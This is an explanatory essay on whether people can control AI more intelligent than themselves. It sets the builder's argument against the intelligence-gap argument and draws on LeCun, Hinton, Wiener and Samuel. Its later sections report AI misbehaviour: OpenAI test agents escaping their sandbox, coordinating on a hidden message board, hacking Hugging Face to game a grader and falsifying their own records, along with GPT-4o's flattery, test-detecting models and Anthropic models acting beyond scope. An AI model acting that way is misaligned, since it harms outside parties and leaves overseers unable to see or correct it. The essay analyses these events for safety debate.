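# Can humans control AI systems more intelligent than themselves? The builder's argument, the intelligence gap and the comparison with a cat

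## What is the dispute about?

AI researchers disagree about whether people could stay in control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The best-known optimist and pessimist are Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who both helped to invent the technology. LeCun expects people to control advanced AI because people design it, and he thinks today's systems are less intelligent than a house cat. Hinton answers that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and that training a system does not give its builders control over it. Most of the argument concerns language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text and then, through further training, to follow instructions and solve tasks.

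A typical exchange began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and mathematicians certified it by computer within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, wrote on the social network X that superintelligence had arrived. He did not name the model or offer specific evidence, as El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied within hours that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, and that no robot comes close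 to what an eight-year-old can do without training. He added, "And let's not talk about cats." NDTV (2026) printed his post in full. One reader objected that a seventeen-year-old has already had seventeen years of training.

Musk and LeCun were arguing about how intelligent machines are, and neither wrote about control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, apparently had the same proof in mind when he warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams presented his warning alongside the view of the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who flatly denies that a superintelligence is coming and instead fears the people who own the technology.

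### Four claims that need separating

Exchanges like this one run together four claims:

1. Language models are not very intelligent. The cat comparison, LeCun's claim that they lack abilities that a house cat has and so are less intelligent than one, is the most famous version.
2. Builders control what they build. Call this the builder's argument: whoever can make a system can also control it.
3. The less intelligent lose control to the more intelligent, at least once the difference is large enough. Call this the gap argument.
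4. Language models do not understand anything. They arrange words without grasping what the words stand for.

Suppose a bank runs a language model that finds holes in computer networks better than any human but cannot plan a wedding. Three of the bank's engineers could disagree about the model without any of them contradicting themselves. Ana, the engineer in charge, thinks it is a dim machine that understands nothing. She also thinks it could escape the bank's network before anyone noticed, because security is poor and the model works fast. She therefore denies that builders control what they build, without relying on the intelligence gap. Her colleague Ben thinks the model is brilliant and understands networks perfectly well, and he is sure he can switch it off whenever he likes. A third engineer might agree with Ben that the model is brilliant and with Ana that it understands nothing,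 as many people would say of a chess computer.

The builder's argument and the gap argument are in tension. If builders always control what they build, and the much less intelligent always lose control to the much more intelligent, then nobody can build a system much more intelligent than themselves. Anyone who expects machines to become much more intelligent than people therefore has to reject or weaken one of the two arguments.

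In July 2026 agents of the AI company OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun responded with the builder's argument, that better builders would have kept control, without arguing that the agents were too stupid to do harm. He told Forlini (2026), in an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software) were "leaky and horribly designed". Hinton interpreted the same incident differently. He told the Guardian, in an interview that Constantin (2026) summarised in *'We're creating alien beings'*, that people used to dismiss rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

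### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions.

Training begins with prediction. A training program feeds the model a passage that a person wrote, say "the cat sat on the", and compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually followed. If the model gave "mat" a probability $p$, the error is $-\ln p$, which falls from about 3.9 at $p = 0.02$ to about 2.3 at $p = 0.10$. For each weight, the program calculates which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the weight a little that way. It repeats this through trillions of words. The average error is the objective, the quantity that training minimizes.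 In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun expresses surprise that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. He attributes this partly to the finite number of possible words, which lets a model assign a probability to each; nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

A model that only predicts text will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers therefore train it further. Experts write example answers for it to imitate. People also rate the model's outputs, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the task is to write a computer program or a mathematical proof, no human rater is needed, because a computer can score the result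 by running the program or checking the proof.

LeCun sees a limit to this. The number of possible questions is infinite, so training always misses a long tail of them, and on those a model that looked brilliant can produce nonsense. He offers this as evidence about intelligence, but it also matters for control, because developers cannot test a model in every situation either. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training on human ratings, thinks that such training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, according to a summary of his lectures in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). High scores usually go to good work, but a rater who misses something can give a high score to bad work.

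To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools and let it take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a line of text that stands for an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next line, and this repeats until the task is complete or someone stops it. The weights do not have to change, so the same model that answered questions in a chat window can send email, move files and write programs, as far as its tools allow.

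The most important fact about these systems for the question of control is that their behaviour comes from training. A programmer who wants the heating to come on below 18 degrees writes a line of code for it, and anyone can read that line to find out why the heating came on. A language model contains no such line. Developers write the training program, choose the text and decide what earns a high score. The training program then sets the weights, and nobody writes the weights or can tell by reading them what the model will do. If developers want a model to refuse to help burglars, they reward refusals in training and then test whether the model also refuses in cases that were not part of the training. They can also put written instructions in front of the user's text, but the weights determine what the model does with those instructions. Firm rules like the one for the heating exist only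 in the software around the model, such as a list of websites that an agent may open.

### Intelligence, superintelligence, alignment and control

A working definition of intelligence for this dispute is the ability to achieve goals across many different situations, whatever those goals are. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's three best-known pioneers, stresses in the CBS News interview *We're racing towards huge dangers* that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they belong to people or to the AI itself.

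LeCun prefers a narrower sense of "intelligence". Months before the Riemann proof, he posted a saying in the spirit of the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know", which The Decoder quoted in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). On this view, intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not stored knowledge or trained skill, so language models are not intelligent at all. The proof challenges this view, because no model can look up the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but it does not refute it. Mathematics is one of the subjects where a computer can score a model's attempts, which makes training more effective there than in most other subjects. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the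 intelligence needed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, though people often use the word more loosely. Hinton told the Guardian that it "means smarter than people", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*, and NDTV noted that researchers haven't agreed on a threshold. By the stricter definition, Musk's announcement was premature, because even a great proof is only one piece of intellectual work. LeCun's reply doesn't fit the definition either, because a system could outdo every living scientist, lawyer and strategist and still be unable to drive a car or clear a table. Whether people could control such a system would remain an open question.

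Alignment is the degree to which a system's own aims match what its developers or users want. Control is people's ability to set what the system does, see what it is doing, correct it, and stop it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a company may be able to switch an agent off at any moment but be unable to tell from thousands of pages of records whether it should. People who cannot see a fault will not correct it and will have no reason to stop the system in time. Hinton worries mostly about this ability to see what a system is doing. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", in which a system that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends. The name refers to the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. He also expects AI systems to move towards internal languages that people cannot follow, as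 ABC Color reported in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

An AI could be aligned with people without being under their control, at least in theory. Hinton has come to hope for a superintelligence like this, one that cares for people as a mother cares for a baby, even though the baby is not in charge. People could also control an AI that is not aligned, as a prison controls its inmates, but only for as long as the restraints hold.

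### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio

Around 2010 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were trying to revive interest in neural networks, which they renamed "deep learning". They succeeded, and in 2018 the three shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They later disagreed about the technology that resulted.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, changed his mind when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Until then, Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter to AI researchers, he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers and received the Nobel Prize in Physics the year after. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming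 decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure unscientific. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody boards a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In his version of the gap argument, then, disaster is a serious risk rather than a certainty. LeCun, then at Meta, did not change his mind. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", which Taylor (2023) quoted in the headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, and in October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all".

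LeCun, Bengio and Hinton each have something at stake. LeCun has left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. The alternative centres on a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions. AMI Labs stands to gain if investors and customers come to think language models are a dead end. "Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun told an audience that was hearing a good deal about AI and job losses, because they have a vested interest in the power of what they sell (Fortune, 2026). The same caution applies to him as an executive chairman. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy AI with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*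 (2026). Governments fund such work only while they take the danger seriously. Hinton's stake is more one of reputation. He has spent three years as the public face of the warning, and the lecture series at which Christiano spoke, which Field (2026) covered in *'Sock puppets'*, is named after him.

These interests explain less than one might expect. According to Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026), LeCun was already arguing in the first months after ChatGPT's release that larger language models would not lead to superintelligence. His employer at the time was building language models. Bengio came to oppose the work that had made him famous.

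LeCun's expectations for AI matter more to the argument than what he sells. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The cat comparison describes today's machines and will no longer apply once AMI Labs or anyone else builds more intelligent ones. He will then have only the builder's argument to support his confidence that humans can control AI.

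## Does building a system mean being able to control it?

Nobody expects a toaster to escape its manufacturer's control, and the builder's argument extends that confidence to AI. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. The builders of an AI system choose its design.
2. The design fixes the system's objective.
3. The objective fixes the system's behaviour.
4. So the builders fix the system's behaviour.

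Fixing a system's behaviour can mean causing it or choosing it. Someone who throws a die causes the number that comes up but doesn't choose it. Builders who cause a system's behaviour without choosing it do not control it. To choose the behaviour, they have to know in advance which design will produce it.

### Makers and what they know

The idea that makers know what they make is much older than computers. In 1656 Thomas Hobbes argued that people can prove things in geometry because they draw the figures themselves, and that they can have a science of politics because they make the state. He argued that they can only guess at the causes of natural things from their effects, because they did not make the natural world. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico turned this into the general principle that only the maker of a thing fully knows it.

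The principle works well for triangles, because whoever defines a triangle supplies everything that a proof about it will use. It works much less well for the state. In Hobbes's own *Leviathan* (1651), people create a sovereign by agreement and must then obey it, with almost no right to take the power back, so they no longer control what they have made even if they understand it perfectly.

Ada Lovelace made the best-known statement of this kind about computers in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote in the notes, which the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, that the Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could not originate anything. She wanted to head off exaggerated ideas about the machine, and she was right about it. Her method for computing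 the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics, needs 25 operation cards, and she could explain what each card was for. Even so, her published table has one division the wrong way round, which shows that orders can differ from what their author meant even in a program this short.

Lovelace's sentence applies only to what we "know how to" order a machine to do. Nobody knows how to order a machine, step by step, to translate a joke or prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Developers train language models because they can't write such orders, so we can't rely on her sentence for assurance about what a language model will do.

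### Wiener and Samuel argue about checkers

By 1960, a computer program could beat its own programmer at checkers. Norbert Wiener used this example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to argue against the belief that a machine must always remain subject to the people who made it. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

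The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored every possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time to work out which weights best separated its wins from its losses, then played on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program was clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it, though still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that these programs "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

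Losing at checkers is a mild way to lose control, since the loser can still switch the machine off. Wiener's better argument was that even if people can understand any machine sooner or later, they may do so only long after it has finished its work. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he gets no signals from them about his position. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

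Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He had written IBM's checkers program, and a photograph in Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows him playing against it in 1959. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer wrote. The passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, repeats almost word for word the belief that Wiener had set out to refute.

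Samuel was right that nothing mysterious had entered the machine. He wrote the rules for adjusting the weights, and those rules and the games together produced the strategy. But he had fixed the program's play only in the weak sense, because he couldn't play the strategy himself. If he could have, he wouldn't have lost to the program.

Samuel never conceded the point. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. The evidence from those two decades gave his view some support. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calmer in 1952 because he then believed computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel thought nobody could have foreseen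 how quickly computers would improve.

### LeCun's brakes and Andreessen's toaster

LeCun made the builder's argument most directly in a December 2023 Wired interview, which AIPressRoom reposted as *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*. He said people wrongly imagine that AI systems will have human motives, such as a wish to dominate, and added, "We'll design them not to." When the interviewer asked about a system that pursues a harmless goal to ruinous lengths, LeCun replied that it would be "extremely stupid" to build a system without guardrails, which are constraints that rule out some actions whatever the task. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

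The comparison with carmakers is fair about motives, since AI companies do not want their products to harm people. But carmakers already know how to make brakes, and they can calculate a stopping distance before a car is built. When LeCun says "we'll design them not to", he is relying on guardrails in a different kind of AI, which would check its actions against built-in objectives. He said in the same interview that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of AI. In a talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and added that language models rely on fine-tuning for this.

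LeCun was more relaxed about present systems in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that fine-tuning always misses a long tail of questions, since some of those questions will be dangerous.

LeCun also said of future AI systems, including superintelligence, "We're going to be their boss", at a conference in March 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*). He said that everyone would have a staff of superintelligent assistants, and that he enjoys working with people smarter than himself. He used the same phrase about being the boss in his conversation with Manyika.

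There he compared the relationship to that of a PhD adviser and a student. But bosses don't build their employees. They control them through wages, contracts, the law and the threat of dismissal, and employees sometimes defraud them anyway. The comparison doesn't explain what would make a superintelligent assistant obey.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the builder's argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His reason for saying that people control AI is that evolution has not given machines a drive to survive, as it has animals. That bears on whether a machine would ever want to fight people, but a machine can do damage without wanting anything. The bottle factory in Wiener's example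 did, and its owner went bankrupt even though people had built, owned and used it.

### Who is the builder?

Premise 1, that builders choose the design, is the hardest of the three to dispute, but it doesn't specify who the builders are. One company may train a language model, a second may train it further for use in hospitals, and a third may connect it to tools. Each company then chooses only part of the design, and nobody has read all of the trillions of words used in training.

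The question is most pressing when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a practice LeCun has long championed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he praises the fact that anybody can use and adapt such models. He also suggests that future open systems could come with a minimum set of guardrails that guarantee they are not dangerous. But people who can retrain a model or edit its code can also remove its guardrails. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke down the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

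Published weights weaken another of LeCun's assurances. He told reporters in Paris in June 2023 that AI will "run on a data center somewhere with an off switch" (Fortune, 2023). Once thousands of people have copied a model, its builder cannot switch off all the copies.

### A boat that never finished the race

Premise 2 is true if "objective" means the objective as written. Wiener warned that the written objective may differ from the one the builders meant, so we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system does well on the written objective but defeats the objective's purpose.

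In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players see the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the agent's objective, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well.

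The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each turn so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and finishing the race earns none. A boat that races properly hits 40 targets in 100 seconds, which earns 40 points a second. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits 3 targets every 6 seconds, which earns 50. Training makes behaviour that earned more points more likely, so once the agent has circled by chance, training pushes it towards circling.

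The builders in this case chose the objective and could read all of it, but they still did not foresee the result. They could see the problem at once because the boat was burning and going in circles, but a language model's bad work is often harder to spot.

### Grown or built?

Premise 3 can fail even when the objective is right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it for doing so. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the far right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the objective could not determine which of the two the agent would learn.

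Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already shown something similar for language in 2019. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same design, objective and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and in a small set of random starting weights. On ordinary test questions, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66%. Choosing a copy by its ordinary test score would therefore have left its behaviour on the swapped sentences to chance.

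People who describe AI as grown, not built, have such results in mind. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared the process to growing a plant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the idea further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that training does not reliably instil the aims it rewards. They compare training with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but whose descendants like sweetness and invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

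Amodei draws a more hopeful conclusion. He wants researchers to learn to understand what happens inside a model, and he hoped that by 2027 they would be able to detect most problems that way. Researchers had already found a pattern of activity in one version of Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in conversations about almost anything. They understood something about that mechanism, but were still a long way from knowing what the whole model would do.

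Amodei also calls this degree of ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which seems too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. People bred sheepdogs for centuries without knowing what a gene was, and shepherds control sheepdogs very well. So growing a system doesn't rule out controlling it. But people can't predict the system's behaviour from its design, as an engineer can with a bridge. They have to test it, and the results apply only to conditions similar to those of the tests.

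### A worm, a toad and a moth

The builder's argument may not hold even for software that people write by hand. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program he had written entirely himself, which copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He did not want it to overload the machines it reached, so before installing itself it checked whether a copy was already running. But an administrator could block it by faking a "yes" to that check, so Morris had the program install itself anyway one time in seven.

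Morris had underestimated how often the worm would revisit the same machine. A machine revisited 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, each sending out more. By a common estimate, perhaps 6,000 computers across the United States slowed to a halt. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help. Morris knew every line of his program, but he had misjudged the network he released it into, and within hours he could no longer correct the program.

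Living things are a closer match for systems that people grow. In 1935 Australian scientists brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were ruining the sugar cane. The toads ate many other things and left most of the beetles alone. Australia now has an estimated 200 million of them, and their poison kills native predators that try to eat them. Nobody designed the toad. Its importers chose it for what it seemed to do elsewhere, and a company chooses which version of a trained model to release in roughly the same way.

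Other releases went well. In the 1920s Australia imported an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis*, to destroy the prickly pear cactus that had overrun vast areas of farmland. Before releasing it, scientists checked that its caterpillars would not eat crops. The moth destroyed most of the cactus within about a decade. Decades later people released it in the Caribbean, and it spread to Florida, where it now threatens native cacti. The Australian tests were sound, but they had not covered Florida's plants.

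LeCun can reply that Morris and the toad's importers did their jobs badly, as he said of whoever designed the leaky sandboxes in July 2026, and no doubt they did. But if every loss of control counts as bad building, the builder's argument is only that builders control the systems they build well enough to control. That gives no reason to expect that the builders of a superintelligence will be good enough.

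### Can engineers get there by trial and error?

LeCun offers the best reply to the arguments above. Engineers rarely foresee how a new machine will behave, so they build a prototype, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and they gain control at the end of this process. His favourite example is the jet engine. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* quotes him as saying that if someone in 1930 had asked how to make a turbojet safe, nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented one. Turbojets later became extremely reliable.

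LeCun returned to the comparison in May 2024, after a departing OpenAI researcher had urged more work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). This time he set it in 1925 and wrote that safe jet travel needed decades of careful engineering, not a magical recipe (post reproduced in Business Process Incubator, *Yann LeCun*). In Seoul he went further and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

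The history of jets supports him, but it also shows what trial and error requires. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. The authorities grounded the fleet, and the navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights until the metal cracked. Repeated pressurisation had fatigued the cabin, and designers built later aircraft to withstand it.

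This worked, first, because the aviation industry, the investigators and the regulators were still there to learn from the crashes that killed passengers. LeCun said on the Fridman podcast that even 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen rocket engines before they got one to work. They can keep trying after each failure because the engines blow up on a test stand.

Even if engineers improve a system with every redesign, the total risk depends heavily on how many serious failures are beyond recovery. Suppose the first version has a 50% chance of a serious failure and each redesign halves that chance. The expected number of serious failures over all versions is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1. If one serious failure in a thousand is beyond recovery, the total risk of an unrecoverable failure is at most 0.1%. If it is one in ten, the risk can approach 10%.

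Yudkowsky and Soares think that for a superintelligence the share is close to 100%, because a system that has defeated its makers won't let them try again. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. LeCun, who told Fridman that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", expects AI to improve gradually, with many weaker systems to learn from first. Gradual progress does help, since the weaker systems will reveal many faults while those faults still do little damage. But the danger could still arrive suddenly, if steadily improving abilities reach the point where a system can escape control.

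Trial and error also needs tests that resemble real use. Before the crashes, De Havilland had tested a section of the Comet's cabin, which lasted for about 18,000 pressurisations. The two aircraft that broke up had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The company had first subjected the test section to much higher pressure to check its strength, and this made the metal around its windows more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that carried passengers.

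Developers of language models face a worse version of this problem. An agent's test environment usually differs from the real one in many small ways, such as fake customers and fake money, and a model that detects them can change its behaviour during the test, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect". De Havilland's engineers misled themselves by accident, and investigators could correct the mistake with a more realistic test because aluminium under the same stresses weakens in a water tank as it does in flight.

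## How well have developers controlled the systems they have built?

Language models usually do what people ask. They shorten a clause for a lawyer or explain a menu to a tourist. In spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and few of them would have come back if it had ignored their instructions. Developers also routinely retrain and replace their models.

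This supports the builder's argument. But a chatbot is easy to control because it only writes text and then waits for a person to reply. Developers have had more trouble with faults that nobody was looking for, and with agents that work for hours or days on their own.

### A flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The company's written guidelines discouraged flattery, so the update had caused behaviour that OpenAI did not intend.

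GPT-4o's training combined several measures of a good answer, each with its own weight. For this update, OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a user writes that she will leave her job tomorrow to sell candles, an answer that calls her brave may earn a thumbs-up more often than one that asks about her savings. The new measure and some other changes had each looked like an improvement alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the measure that had kept flattery in check.

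OpenAI also failed to see the problem before release. None of its tests measured flattery, the test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the written instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

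Correcting the model was easy once OpenAI knew what was wrong. The company ran GPT-4o on its own computers and had kept the old version, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. Users could also recognise the fault from a few conversations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them hacked another company. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI gave the models weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

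OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found ways onto the internet and set up a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

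Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents worked out the hidden codes by another route, but in their reasoning they assumed that the marking program would also check how they had got them. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's marking program had no such check, so the codes they already had would have passed without the attack.

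Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, largely to help the group's research into cheating. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Some refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. The agents' reasoning contradicts the claim in early Fortune coverage (2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking. It also contradicts the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who told CNN that such agents "didn't know they're cheating", as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*.

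OpenAI had several warnings, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May one of its teams noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Their repair happened to wipe the agents' message board, but they restarted the tests and the agents had a new board within days.

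Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and cut them off on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

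OpenAI had thus failed to determine what the agents did, and its attempt to correct them in early July had failed too. It was able to stop them as soon as it tried. It began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alarm and later locked away the research model's weights. But for most of those eight days, like Wiener's operator with the off switch, it had no sign that it should stop them.

Even after the attack, it was hard to work out what had happened. The agents had tested ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, aimed at the marking program rather than at people. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

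### Anthropic's open doors

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches in the same month and had reported four by September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In all four, staff had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned a fictional company to attack but reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. A research model broke into unrelated accounts before it stopped.

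Opus 4.7 did roughly what Anthropic had told it to do, but to the wrong company. Anthropic had misjudged where its program was running, as Robert Morris had misjudged the early internet, and nobody stopped the model before it did damage. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and went on to read a stranger's personal information. A model that is trying to stop should be the easiest kind to control, but Anthropic had not given it a working way to stop.

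### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some training of its newest models, moving staff to security and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

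The shelved release is the developers' best result in this record, because OpenAI noticed the fault before releasing the model and then withheld it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had learned of the fault from the public.

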